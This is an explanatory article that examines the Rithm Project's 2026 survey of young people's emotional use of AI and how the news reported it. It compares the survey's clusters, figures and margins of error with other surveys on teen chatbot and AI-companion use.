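# The survey of young people's emotional relationships with AI reported by The 74

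## The survey and how it reached the news

In March 2026 the Rithm Project, an American nonprofit concerned with human relationships in the age of artificial intelligence, published a survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 about how they use AI and whom else they have to talk to. The education news site The 74 wrote an article about the findings, and local television stations republished it that summer. On 23 November AccuTrain, a company that trains school staff, published *Teens Turn to AI Believing It's Less Risky than Opening up to People* (2026), which was very probably a digest of the same article.

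According to that headline, many young people now take personal troubles to a chatbot because they have judged it safer than a person. The Rithm Project's researchers have plenty of evidence that young people do this, but less evidence for the reason, and the phrase "less risky" does not seem to be theirs.

### From the report to the newsletter

The report's full title is *Youth, AI, and the Relationships That Shape Them: Nine Portraits*. On 24 April, Morrison (2026) announced it to a New York network of after-school educators in *Youth, AI, and the Relationships that Shape Them from The Rithm Project*. The 74's article spread more widely because Stacker, a news organization that distributes finished stories to other outlets, passed it on to local stations. KRDO ran it as *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*, KEYT had the same text online by 7 August, and KQ2 also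 ran it. KRDO's copy has no byline or original date, but the writer calls one college student a "rising junior", an American term for a student in the summer before their third year, which suggests the article was written in the middle of 2026.

AccuTrain's one-line summary credits The 74 with an article about a new survey of young people's "emotional relationships with AI". The summary doesn't name the survey, so the link to the Rithm Project is an inference. The descriptions match well, since The 74's writer called the Rithm findings "a detailed portrait of how young people use AI and why", and AccuTrain promised "a detailed look" at much the same thing. The timing fits less well, because a survey from March was hardly new in late November, and more recent surveys were available by then.

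The most recent was a Gallup survey of friendship. Gault (2026) covered it for the technology site 404 Media in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, five days before the newsletter item. More than 16,000 young people around the world took part, and 33 percent said they had an AI companion, according to the extract in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). On 30 October, the NPR story *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) had covered two more surveys, one by Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, and one by the JED Foundation, a youth mental health organization. Earlier in October, the Knight Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos had released research on young people and free speech that included questions about chatbots.

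No known article in The 74 covers any of these, while its article on the Rithm survey matches the summary. AccuTrain's newsletter also consists largely of short digests of other outlets' stories. An older batch, AccuTrain's *K-12 Key Trends to Monitor in 2024*, uses the same phrase, "according to an article in The 74". A digest can easily appear some months after its source. The identification is therefore probable but not certain. The uncertainty affects only the origin of one headline, not the survey's findings.

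### Where "less risky" came from

The syndicated version of The 74's article gives no percentage for young people who believe that AI is less risky than people. It comes closest in its opening sentence, which refers to "the safety of artificial intelligence". Alison Lee, the survey's lead researcher, then recalls a high school student telling her that nobody dances at prom anymore, because someone will film the dancers and the whole school will see them looking stupid. Lee concludes that young people feel they lack permission to be their unfiltered selves. Later, Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell University student who consulted on the report, says of turning to AI that "it just keeps feeling easier than the alternative". An editor could reasonably summarize these passages as "less risky", though the prom story is one girl's remark about phones and Instagram, and "easier" does not mean "safer", since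 people often choose the easier option without thinking about danger.

Two detailed outside accounts of the report contain no such percentage either. The fuller one, Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, lists "barriers to vulnerability" among the questionnaire's subjects, so the researchers asked what stops people from opening up, but that is different from asking respondents to compare the risks of a chatbot and a friend.

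Other researchers came closer, finding almost exactly the belief in the newsletter's headline. Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health, and Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving held interviews and focus groups with 30 people aged 14 to 22 in the spring of 2026. According to MindSite News' *More Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support* (2026), participants' reasons for confiding in AI included safety from judgment and a sense that nobody could use their words against them later. A study of 30 people can show that some young people hold this belief and how they describe it, but not how common it is.

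In the Knight-Ipsos research, 48 percent of high-school-aged respondents who used AI chatbots said they felt freer speaking to a chatbot than to the people in their lives. Werdmuller (2026) reports this figure accurately in a blog post, but the post's title, *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*, turns the finding into a claim about trust. A teenager may speak freely to a chatbot because its opinion doesn't matter much, which is not trust in the usual sense.

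### The researchers and what they asked

Michelle Culver, a co-author of the report, founded the Rithm Project in 2024. According to XPRIZE's *Michelle Culver*, she started out teaching fifth grade in Compton, California, and became an executive vice president at Teach For America, which recruits new teachers for schools in poor districts. Lee is the Rithm Project's chief R&D officer. Her professional profile, *Alison Lee*, lists a Columbia University doctorate in cognitive science in education and earlier research on user safety and responsible AI at Meta and Instagram.

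Awakin's *Listening For The Future* (2025) describes the organization as "dedicated to rethreading the fabric of human relationship in the digital age", and Omidyar Network, a funder of work on technology and society, names it among its partners. That mission is worth keeping in mind when reading the team's interpretation of its counts. But the team also published results that don't support simple alarm about AI. The respondents with the strongest social lives and well-being belonged to the largest group, people who use AI frequently but only for information and tasks.

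Lee asks both how young people's social surroundings lead them to AI and how AI affects their relationships, as she explained in UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*. The questionnaire therefore covered much besides technology. In *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data*, Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, singles out the questions on belonging and on feeling like a burden to others, which she thinks set it apart from surveys that only count users. The researchers also measured several habits they class as high-risk, including dependence on AI, replacing people with AI, and emotional reliance, which means using AI for comfort in a way that is hard to cut back or that takes the place of human support. In The Rithm Project's *It’s there when people aren’t*, the team adds hiding one's AI use from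 others to the list.

Young people helped frame the questions and interpret the answers, and the team held follow-up interviews. In testing, many young people were put off by the term "AI companion", which carried a stigma, so the researchers asked about "AI characters" instead. The wording probably affected the results, because respondents who find a label embarrassing have a reason to say no to it.

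Fifteen percent of respondents have relationships with "personified AI," the Rithm Project's term for characters or personas with which a user has a continuing relationship, but the researchers judge that AI is already reshaping the real-life relationships of about 45 percent. About 53 percent set clear boundaries and use AI alongside human support. Sixty-one percent said their parents rarely or never talk to them about AI, and 53 percent said the same of their teachers. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by type of use and found that feeling like a burden to others was far more closely associated with dependent use than having few friends was.

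AccuTrain's word "teens" is a poor description of this group, whose ages ranged from 13 to 24. Seven of those twelve ages are 18 or over, so if the respondents were spread evenly across the range, about 58 percent of them were adults. The person in The 74's article who talks about burdening others is a 24-year-old man. He may have much the same reasons for talking to a chatbot as a 14-year-old girl, but his circumstances are different, and a single figure for both ages can hide a large gap between them.

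### How to read the figures

Surveys differ in what they count as an AI companion. Some researchers count only apps built for companionship, such as Character.AI or Replika, while others count any chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, including general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. In a 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, Common Sense Media found that 72 percent had used AI companions, nearly five times the Rithm Project's 15 percent for personified AI. Common Sense Media defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), that definition included ChatGPT and Claude as well as the dedicated apps.

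Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, was surprised by the 72 percent. According to his slides, teens were told in the questionnaire that the survey was not about homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. Even so, he told Education Week (2025) that some might have confused companions with the language models underlying them. The two percentages come from different questions put to different age groups, so they don't estimate the same quantity.

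Both organizations' samples were representative, so the Rithm Project's 2,383 respondents should resemble the country's young people in age, sex, race, region, income and similar traits. Researchers usually achieve this by recruiting from a carefully built panel and then weighting the answers, which means counting those from under-represented groups more heavily. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) followed this practice. The polling firm Ipsos drew 1,458 teenagers, each with a parent, from its national panel, and Pew published a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

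The margin of error covers chance differences in who is sampled. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. With 2,383 people and an answer that splits them evenly, this comes to about 2 points. The margin is larger for smaller groups. The 18 percent of Rithm respondents who use AI for personal and emotional support are only about 430 people, so a percentage within that group could be off by nearly 5 points. The true margins are probably wider because weighting reduces precision. For Pew's sample, the formula gives 2.6 points, but the margin is 3.3. No margin accounts for people who misunderstand a question or would rather not admit something.

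A percentage is a share of some group, and the most common mistake in repeating a sound figure is to lose track of that group. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) gives the Rithm Project's 18 percent as a share of "American teens", but it is a share of all respondents, who were aged 13 to 24. Another Hopelab article correctly reports that nearly half of those who already use AI for emotional support turn to it more often than to the people in their lives. If those users are the 18 percent, that is less than 9 percent of all respondents. This "nearly half" is easy to confuse with the other one in The 74's article, the 45 percent of all respondents whose relationships AI is supposedly reshaping.

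According to The 74's article, "virtually every survey respondent" described a crisis or a rupture with someone that drove them to AI. This can't be true of the 2,383 respondents as a whole, since 28 percent of them rarely or never use AI. The remark makes more sense as a description of the young people the team interviewed about their emotional use.

A survey taken once can show that two things tend to occur in the same people, but it can't show which came first or whether a third thing causes both. The JED Foundation, for instance, found higher levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness among students who went to AI for company or in hard times. Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), an essay on those results, suggests that children who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. In the Rithm data, the association seems to run the opposite way.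 The people who rarely or never use AI were the most isolated and had elevated loneliness, anxiety and sadness. This doesn't show that using AI would help them, because they were also the poorest group, and poverty could well explain both their isolation and their lack of AI use.

The researchers acknowledge this limit in The Rithm Project's *What Don't We Know?*, where they call the study a "snapshot" and describe asking 37 experts what remains unknown about AI's lasting effects. Some of the language around the report is bolder, including the causal words "reshaping" and "driver". Rajesh told The 74 that the driver of risky AI use is "feeling like a burden" and not necessarily isolation. The survey shows that this feeling and risky AI use go together. The feeling may come first, as he thinks, but AI use could also sustain it, because someone who takes every problem to a chatbot for a year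 doesn't find out in that time that friends don't mind listening.

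## How the survey sorted young people

The survey grew out of interviews in December 2024, when the Rithm Project's researchers asked young people why they turned to AI and what they liked about it. On a panel that the UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent recorded in March 2026, Lee recalled them saying that AI didn't judge them, brought no consequences and gave good advice. The team then wrote a questionnaire to find out how many others felt this way, and 2,383 people answered it in November 2025. The report came out four months later.

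### The questions

Respondents counted their friends and the adults they could go to for help. They also rated how often they could "be real" with the people around them, how often they felt like a burden when asking for help, and how often they knew how to ask. The researchers took the phrase "be real" directly from the interviews. The questions on AI covered what respondents used it for, how they used it, and whether they had habits that the team considers risky, such as going to AI before people when upset or alone, feeling an urge to use it more and more, or feeling emotionally attached to it.

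Many of these questions begin with "how often", so the answers fall on a scale. To report that someone does or doesn't feel like a burden, an analyst has to choose a cutoff, and a cutoff at "sometimes" gives a much bigger group than one at "often". Neither Lee nor Fisher explains which cutoffs the team used.

The team also invited respondents who used AI to process emotions or get relationship advice to describe what they had asked it. This produced about 1,500 written answers, which Lee used AI to sort by subject. Many respondents were venting or trying to work out a strong feeling. Others wanted help with a conflict, such as a fight with a father, or with reading signals, such as whether eye contact from a girl meant she was interested. A language model can sort answers like these quickly and is probably accurate enough to identify the main subjects. Researchers usually check the sorting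 by having people label a sample by hand and counting how often their labels match the model's. On the panel, Lee did not mention such a check or give percentages for the subjects.

Hannah Groos, a Duke University student and youth fellow of the project, was one of the young people who helped with the study. She writes in The Rithm Project's newsletter that she was on the survey team.

The Rithm survey took only four months to go from questionnaire to report. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon who sat on the panel with Lee, said academic research usually takes six or seven years to go from idea to outcome. The survey's pace was much closer to that of Lee's earlier teams at technology companies, which finished studies in three months. This speed made the findings unusually current when they appeared, though by December 2026 the answers were a year old. It may also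 help explain why the team's public accounts contain so little technical detail.

### Who answered

Both Spark & Stitch Institute and Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) describe the survey as nationally representative. The available accounts, including those by Lee, Fisher and The 74's writer, don't explain how the team achieved this. They leave out who recruited the respondents and from what list, how the team weighted the answers, how many people declined to take part, and any margin of error.

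Other pollsters routinely publish these details. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) includes the questions, the responses, a methodology and a margin of error. AP-NORC Center's *Survey Methodology* (2025), written for a poll of 13- to 17-year-olds, gives the interview dates and the sources of the respondents. Some belonged to a probability panel, whose organizers choose households at random, and others came from non-probability sources, which usually means people who signed up to take surveys online.

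Volunteer samples and randomly recruited samples can both be made to match the census on age, sex, race and region, but this can't correct for a trait that nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than most. If the Rithm respondents were volunteers, the true share of young people who rarely or never use AI could well be higher than the survey's 28 percent. Random recruitment also has a problem, because most people decline to take part. One American Press Institute survey that used a probability panel had a cumulative response rate of 8.6 percent.

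So "nationally representative" is a reasonable description to repeat, but an outsider can't yet check it.

### Four clusters and nine portraits

The researchers first grouped the respondents into four clusters by how they use AI, then divided the clusters into nine narrower types, which the report calls portraits. Fisher calls them "personas", a word product designers use for an imaginary typical customer.

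**People who rarely or never use AI** make up 28 percent of the sample. Of these, 55 percent (about 15 percent of the sample) are Conscious Abstainers, who distrust AI or believe it is harmful. One of them, an 18-year-old, had cut back after noticing that they weren't retaining anything they learned with AI's help. The other 45 percent (about 13 percent of the sample) are AI Non-Participants, who don't know how to use AI or aren't sure what it would do for them.

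Some non-users, the Conscious Abstainers, have chosen not to use AI. The loneliness and isolation that the team found among non-users were concentrated in another group, the Non-Participants. Young people from low-income households were three times less likely than others to engage with AI, according to KRDO's copy of The 74's article. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 34 percent were Conscious Abstainers, compared with 13.5 percent of other respondents. Will Liem, a researcher who works with LGBTQ+ teenagers, told The Rithm Project that many of his participants had turned against AI in 2025 after reading about its environmental impact, its labor practices and the sources of its training data.

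**People who use AI for information and tasks (39 percent).** The largest cluster uses general-purpose chatbots for homework and research, but not in their emotional lives. (Fisher gives the share as 40 percent, presumably because of rounding.) About half are Intentional Connectors, who have strong social lives and treat AI as a tool. The rest are Brave Faces, who use AI in the same way but feel far less connected to other people and are more than twice as likely to feel that their problems make them a burden.

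Fisher worries that young people in the Brave Face group might come to depend on AI in a moment of need. This is a prediction, since by the survey's definition the group was not using AI mainly for comfort in November 2025.

**People who use AI for personal and emotional support (18 percent).** People in this cluster vent to AI about a tough day, ask it for relationship advice and work through feelings with it. Among them, Social Processors rarely or never turn to AI more than to people when they are upset. Private Processors tend to choose AI over people because they feel unable to bring their problems to anyone.

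Accounts of the report don't give the split between these two portraits. But Hopelab says "nearly half" of emotional users turn to AI more often than to people. Those users are Private Processors almost by definition, so the portrait probably covers a little under half of the cluster, or roughly 8 percent of the sample.

**People who talk to AI characters or personas (15 percent).** These young people have relationships with personified AI and give it a human role. They showed the most high-risk use, and their use worries the researchers most. Fisher and Spark & Stitch Institute between them name six portraits, which fill the other clusters, two in each. The remaining three must therefore belong here, but neither account names or defines them.

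### The 45 percent and the 53 percent

The clusters don't clearly account for the 45 percent of young people whose relationships AI is supposedly reshaping. The two clusters with obvious emotional involvement, people who seek support from AI and people who talk to AI characters, add up to only 33 percent. The researchers must therefore be counting at least another 12 percent, about 286 respondents, who use AI for practical purposes or hardly at all. That number is larger if some members of the emotional clusters don't qualify.

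The 74's writer doesn't explain how the team arrived at 45 percent, and neither do Lee or Fisher. The missing 12 points may come from counting only some of the Brave Faces, the obvious group to include. Brave Faces make up nearly 20 percent of the sample, so counting all of them would push the total past 52 percent.

The 45 percent figure could also come from a direct question and have little to do with the clusters. Lee mentioned asking young people what effect their emotional use of AI had on them, and many replied that they understood their feelings better or felt readier to talk to the people in their lives. There were also 1,500 written answers, although the two emotional clusters contain only about 786 people. Either many of those people gave more than one answer, or a good number of supposedly practical users also ask AI about a fight or a crush now and then. If the latter is true,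 45 percent would be quite believable.

The survey's estimate of how many young people are affected could be 33, 45 or about 72 percent, depending on what counts as an effect on relationships. The highest figure comes from one of the report's main takeaways, quoted by Spark & Stitch Institute, which begins "Almost all AI use has relational impact". Taken literally, that would put the share near 72 percent, the total for the three clusters that use AI more than rarely. The 33 percent figure has the clearest definition and is the safest to repeat.

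"Reshaping" can also mean improvement. If a girl works out with ChatGPT how to apologize to a friend, and then apologizes, AI has influenced their friendship, probably for the better.

The 74 reports that 53 percent of the young people surveyed set clear boundaries and use AI alongside human support. Spark & Stitch Institute describes the same 53 percent as young people "across portraits" who use AI relationally with intention and agency. These descriptions cover different people. A student who only asks Gemini about chemistry might fit the first but not the second, because she has clear boundaries but isn't using AI relationally. If 53 percent do use AI relationally, then at least 20 percent of the sample does so while outside the two emotional clusters, which again suggests that the "information and tasks" cluster is less practical than its label implies.

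The young people whom AI has affected (45 percent) and those who have limited its role (53 percent) probably overlap, even though the two figures add up to 98. If both groups include only people who use AI more than rarely, they have to fit within 72 percent of the sample, so at least 26 percent of the sample must belong to both (45 + 53 − 72 = 26). The groups could be separate only if they included many of the rare users.

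### How many people stand behind each type

If a little under half of the roughly 429 respondents in the support cluster are Private Processors, the survey's findings about that group come from about 200 people, which limits how much can be concluded from the percentages.

When a group of n people splits evenly on an answer, the margin of error for a simple random sample is 0.98 ÷ √n, so a group has to be four times as large to halve its margin. The whole sample is about twelve times the size of the Private Processor group, so the group's margin is about three and a half times as wide, at 6.9 points instead of 2.0.

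| Group | Share of sample | People (approx.) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 2,383 | 2.0 |
| Rarely or never use AI | 28% | 667 | 3.8 |
| Conscious Abstainers | 15% | 367 | 5.1 |
| AI Non-Participants | 13% | 300 | 5.7 |
| Information and tasks | 39% | 929 | 3.2 |
| Intentional Connectors | about 20% | 465 | 4.5 |
| Brave Faces | about 20% | 465 | 4.5 |
| Personal and emotional support | 18% | 429 | 4.7 |
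| Social Processors | perhaps 10% | 229 | 6.5 |
| Private Processors | perhaps 8% | 200 | 6.9 |
| AI characters or personas | 15% | 357 | 5.2 |
| Each of its three portraits, on average | 5% | 119 | 9.0 |

If the survey found that half of Private Processors did something, the true share could easily be from 43 to 57 percent. For the three portraits of people who talk to AI characters, the range would be about 41 to 59 percent.

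These margins are too small because they leave out the precision lost to weighting, which statisticians call the design effect. The American Press Institute includes this loss in its published margin of 4.3 points and warns that margins may be higher for subgroups. If weighting widened the Rithm margins as much as Pew's, by a factor of nearly 1.3, they would be about 2.6 points for the whole sample and 8.9 for the Private Processors.

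The margin of error is smaller for answers that are very rare or very common. Fisher reports that only 7 percent of Private Processors felt they always had someone to turn to, or 14 people in a group of 200. The margin for that figure is about 3.5 points, so the true share is probably below 11 percent, and the finding that few of them have such support is reliable.

Private Processors were "more than twice as likely" as Social Processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more, but this ratio is harder to judge because Fisher and Spark & Stitch Institute both report it without the underlying percentages. Chance could hardly account for a gap between 40 and 20 percent, but it could produce a gap between 8 and 4 percent, which would be about 16 people against 9.

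The gap between LGBTQ+ abstainers and other respondents is also well outside the margin of error. The published percentages imply that only about 220 respondents were LGBTQ+, assuming that everyone was counted as either LGBTQ+ or not. The margin of error on their 34 percent is therefore about 6 points, while the gap is more than 20.

### What the types reveal, and who drew the lines

The best argument for sorting people into types is that an average can describe nobody. If, for illustration, 25 percent of Intentional Connectors and 55 percent of Brave Faces felt like a burden to others, the average across the two halves of the cluster would be 40 percent. A school counselor who planned around that number would overestimate the trouble among Intentional Connectors and underestimate it among Brave Faces. Both halves use AI for the same things, so a survey that asked only about AI use would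 not have separated them. Fisher makes the same point about the support cluster, whose members look alike until someone asks about the people around them.

The survey sorted respondents into nine groups. The public accounts don't explain how the number of groups and the boundaries between them were chosen.

The simplest way is to write rules, for example that anyone who talks to an AI character goes into the fourth cluster. The alternative is to have a computer look for people with similar answers. In k-means clustering, a common technique, the analyst converts each person's answers into a list of numbers and chooses a number of groups, k. The program starts with k provisional centers and assigns everyone to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its members, reassigns everyone, and repeats these steps until nobody changes groups. In effect it is trying to minimize

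Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ stands for one person's answers, cᵢ for the center of that person's group, and the sum runs over all respondents.

Adding a group never raises the lowest possible sum, which reaches zero when every respondent is a group of one. A better fit alone therefore can't show whether there are four kinds of young people or nine. Analysts usually stop adding groups when another one barely improves the fit, or when the groups no longer make sense to them. They also choose which questions to include and how much weight to give each, and those choices shift the boundaries between groups. Other techniques have stricter tests for the number of groups, but they still depend on the questions and the analyst's assumptions.

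Surgo Health, a health research company, surveyed more than 1,300 people of the same ages and sorted them into six segments. Its questionnaire was different, so neither team is necessarily wrong, but the mismatch makes it hard to regard nine as the true number of types among American youth. Surgo's researchers also distinguish young people for whom AI is a bridge to support from those for whom it is a substitute for care, which is close to the Rithm Project's distinction between Social and Private Processors. Because two teams working with different samples drew a similar distinction, it deserves more confidence than the number of types.

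The Rithm Project also didn't divide every cluster by the same standard. It divided non-users by their reasons for not using AI, practical users by their social lives, and people who seek emotional support by whether they turn to AI before people. A lonely Conscious Abstainer and a popular one therefore share a portrait, while two practical users with the same difference in friendships would be in separate portraits. This means that comparing portraits across clusters can easily mislead.

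Some differences between the groups may simply reflect how the researchers sorted people. If they used social connection to separate Brave Faces from Intentional Connectors, it is not a finding that Brave Faces are less connected. The same applies to Private Processors' preference for AI over people. A difference counts as evidence only if the researchers left that question out of the sorting. Brave Faces' higher rate of feeling like a burden and Private Processors' urge to use AI more may well qualify, but confirming this would require the list of questions used in the sorting.

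The clusters also assign each person a single kind of use, since their shares add up to exactly 100 percent. But the same person might write essays with ChatGPT, complain to it about a roommate and talk to an AI character. If the survey sorted people by their most intimate use, then 15 percent is the share of young people who have any such relationship with an AI character. If it sorted them by their main use, the true share is higher, because some of those people are in the other clusters.

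The Rithm team seems aware that its types are rough. It turned the portraits into cards for conversations between adults and young people, and one of the suggested questions is how a portrait might be limiting. Whether there are eight types or ten hardly matters in those conversations, but their roughness matters more when someone quotes the share of young people in a type as though membership were permanent. One 24-year-old participant, for example, went back to AI after a break. If he had filled in the questionnaire during the break, he would probably have been among the 28 percent who rarely or never use it.

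## How common emotional use of AI is

The Rithm Project classed 18 percent of its respondents as using AI for personal and emotional support, and another 15 percent as having relationships with AI characters. Other published figures for what sounds like the same behavior range from 12 to 72 percent, and one British figure is higher still. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Researchers who ask specifically about emotional support tend to get figures between 10 and 20 percent. The much higher figures also include casual chat and one-off experiments, or exclude people who don't use AI.

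### Asking about emotional support

Pew Research Center reported the lowest of the well-known figures, from a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Twelve percent said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16 percent for casual conversation. Both are shares of all teens, including the roughly one in three who don't use chatbots. Far more had used chatbots to search for information (57 percent) or get help with schoolwork (54 percent).

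In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report that 19.2 percent of all respondents, not only of chatbot users, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. The team, led by researchers at RAND, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, the same month as the Rithm Project's survey. They gave examples of chatbots and asked whether respondents had ever used one. They then asked the chatbot users whether they had ever sought its advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

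Age explains much of the gap between Pew's 12 percent and RAND's 19 percent. In the RAND survey, 24.1 percent of those aged 18 to 21 had asked for such advice, and this age group made up 40.4 percent of the weighted sample. It contributes 9.7 of the 19.2 points (0.404 × 24.1). That leaves 9.5 points for the 59.6 percent who were 12 to 17, a rate of about 16 percent. Pew's 12 percent and this 16 percent each have a margin of error of two or three points, so the surveys' results for minors may barely differ. The wording could account for the rest, since a student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam fits RAND's question better than Pew's.

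The Rithm Project's 18 percent is close to RAND's 19.2 percent partly by coincidence. The Rithm team put each person in only one cluster, so the 18 percent leaves out anyone in the cluster for AI characters who also seeks emotional support from AI. Depending on how many people in that cluster do so, the Rithm figure comparable to RAND's could be anywhere from 18 to 33 percent. The Rithm respondents were also somewhat older, and use rises with age in the RAND data.

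Among RAND respondents who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3 percent had told no one, 28.0 percent had told a friend and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Those who had told no one were about 12 percent of all young people (0.192 × 63.3). The 63.3 percent figure is based on only 184 users, so its margin of error is at least 7 points.

In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), co-author Jonathan Cantor concludes that many young people appear to be seeking mental health advice from chatbots without the knowledge of parents or clinicians. That is reasonable, but those who told no one were not necessarily hiding it. More than half of these users hardly ever ask a chatbot for such advice, and someone who did it once on a bad evening might not think it worth mentioning. McBain and colleagues know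 of no comparable study of how often young people tell their parents about conventional mental health care, so they have no baseline for the 63 percent who told no one.

The secrecy may also affect the surveys. Both Pew and RAND reached minors through adults in the household who already belonged to a survey panel. A teenager who has told nobody about these conversations may not want to report them in a survey that a parent approved. If so, the true figures are somewhat higher than 12 and 19 percent.

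For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a polling firm asked 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 how often they used AI for various purposes, including "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Of those who used AI, 37 percent had done this at least once. Since 86 percent of the children used AI, that is about 32 percent of all of them. The same calculation gives about 35 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 44 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. These teen figures are around three times Pew's, although the two questions sound much the same.

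The two surveys probably differ because "personal problems" is a broad phrase, since the habit can hardly have tripled in the five months between them. A boy who asks a chatbot what to text a friend after an argument has discussed a personal problem, but he might not say he had received emotional support. Asking "how often" may matter too, because a respondent can admit to doing something less than once a month without feeling that it describes them. That answer accounted for 14 of the 37 points.

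Fifty-six percent of the same children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings or personal problems, 32 percent said a friend and 5 percent said a chatbot. About a third of children have tried talking to AI about such things, far more than would turn to it first.

### What counts as a companion

The best-known high figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the report on Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. When asked how often they interacted with AI companions, 72 percent gave an answer other than "never". Before asking this, the researchers defined companions to include ChatGPT and Claude when teens used them that way. Their examples of companion use included talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters, but also chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your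 mind".

Under this definition, a teenager who once chatted with ChatGPT about a football match had used an AI companion. Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that he suspected some respondents had also counted ordinary chatbot use, but still thought "a lot of kids" were probably using companions.

Another answer in the survey supports his suspicion. When the researchers asked teens how they used or viewed AI companions, 46 percent chose "as a tool or program", while only 33 percent chose any of the social uses. Teens who were thinking of a homework chatbot would likely choose "tool", though some of the 46 percent may have meant only that they know Character.AI is software.

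The 33 percent is itself a mixture:

| Use of AI companions | Share of all teens |
|---|---|
| Conversation or social practice | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-playing or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |
| Any of these | 33% |

The separate uses add up to more than 33 percent because teens could choose several. The 12 percent for emotional support matches the figure Pew Research Center published the following February. So although this survey is known for its 72 percent figure and Pew's for its 12 percent figure, their results match on roughly the same question.

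Researchers can also apply the word "companion" themselves, without asking respondents whether it fits. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted people as "AI companion users" if they had used systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini for social, emotional and personal purposes. It found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet met this definition, though many of them probably wouldn't say they have a companion. The center surveyed only adults, so its figure can't be compared with those for teens, but it shows how much the result depends on who applies the label. The Rithm Project avoided the term.

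As Gault reports it, the Gallup survey of November 2026 is ambiguous about whether respondents had continuing relationships with AI. He writes first that 33 percent "said they had an AI companion" and later that 33 percent had used AI "as a companion". The first wording suggests a continuing relationship, as does the Rithm Project's 15 percent figure for AI characters, but the second would include someone who turned to ChatGPT on one lonely evening.

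Gallup's 33 percent comes from an online survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Respondents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom showed the least interest in AI, with about 20 percent using it daily compared with almost 40 percent in Brazil. The share of young Americans using AI for companionship may well be below 33 percent.

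About 93 percent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33 percent had an AI companion. If both percentages are shares of the whole sample, at least 26 percent had both (93 + 33 − 100 = 26). That means at least 79 percent of the companion users also had a strong in-person friendship.

The broadest measure of emotional use is the JED Foundation's, which OPB reported in October 2026. Of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, 90 percent had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also turned to it for company or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The last part covers when students turn to AI, but not what they want from it. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old interviewed for the same story, uses a chatbot when she is "overwhelmed with a bunch of tasks" and has it put them in order. She could truthfully say that she uses AI when overwhelmed,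 although she uses it to plan her work.

The psychologist Anne Maheux, who was not involved in the research, told NPR that roughly as many children now seemed to use AI for emotional support or coping as for homework. That is a reasonable reading of the JED result, but it doesn't fit the surveys with narrower questions. In Pew's data, homework help is more than four times as common as emotional support. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 85 percent of young AI users had used it for schoolwork and 37 percent for feelings or personal problems.

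Common Sense Media also released research in October. It found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion", and that nearly three-quarters of children had used chatbots by age 13. These figures cover any kind of use, so they include children who have only asked a chatbot factual questions.

The choice of question can change which young people seem most involved. In the RAND survey, 25.0 percent of female respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with about 14 percent of males. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, asked American teens who use chatbots how often they did so to socialize. Thirty-nine percent of boys said often or almost always, compared with 24 percent of girls. For expressing thoughts and feelings, the figures were 35 percent of boys and 26 percent of girls.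 The samples also differ, so the wording may not fully explain the contrast. But a school that saw only one of these surveys could easily conclude that the issue mainly concerned one sex.

### Ever or regularly

Questions about whether someone has "ever" done something count people who tried it only once. They are useful for measuring how far a technology has spread, but they are a poor measure of habits. Three of the surveys include enough detail to separate regular use from having ever tried it. The table gives every figure as a share of everyone surveyed, including those who never use AI.

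| What respondents did | Ever | Monthly or more | Weekly or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacted with AI companions, ages 13–17 (Robb and Mann) | 72% | 52% | 34% | 13% |
| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, ages 9–17 (Common Sense Media) | 32% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Asked a chatbot for mental health advice, ages 12–21 (McBain and colleagues) | 19% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

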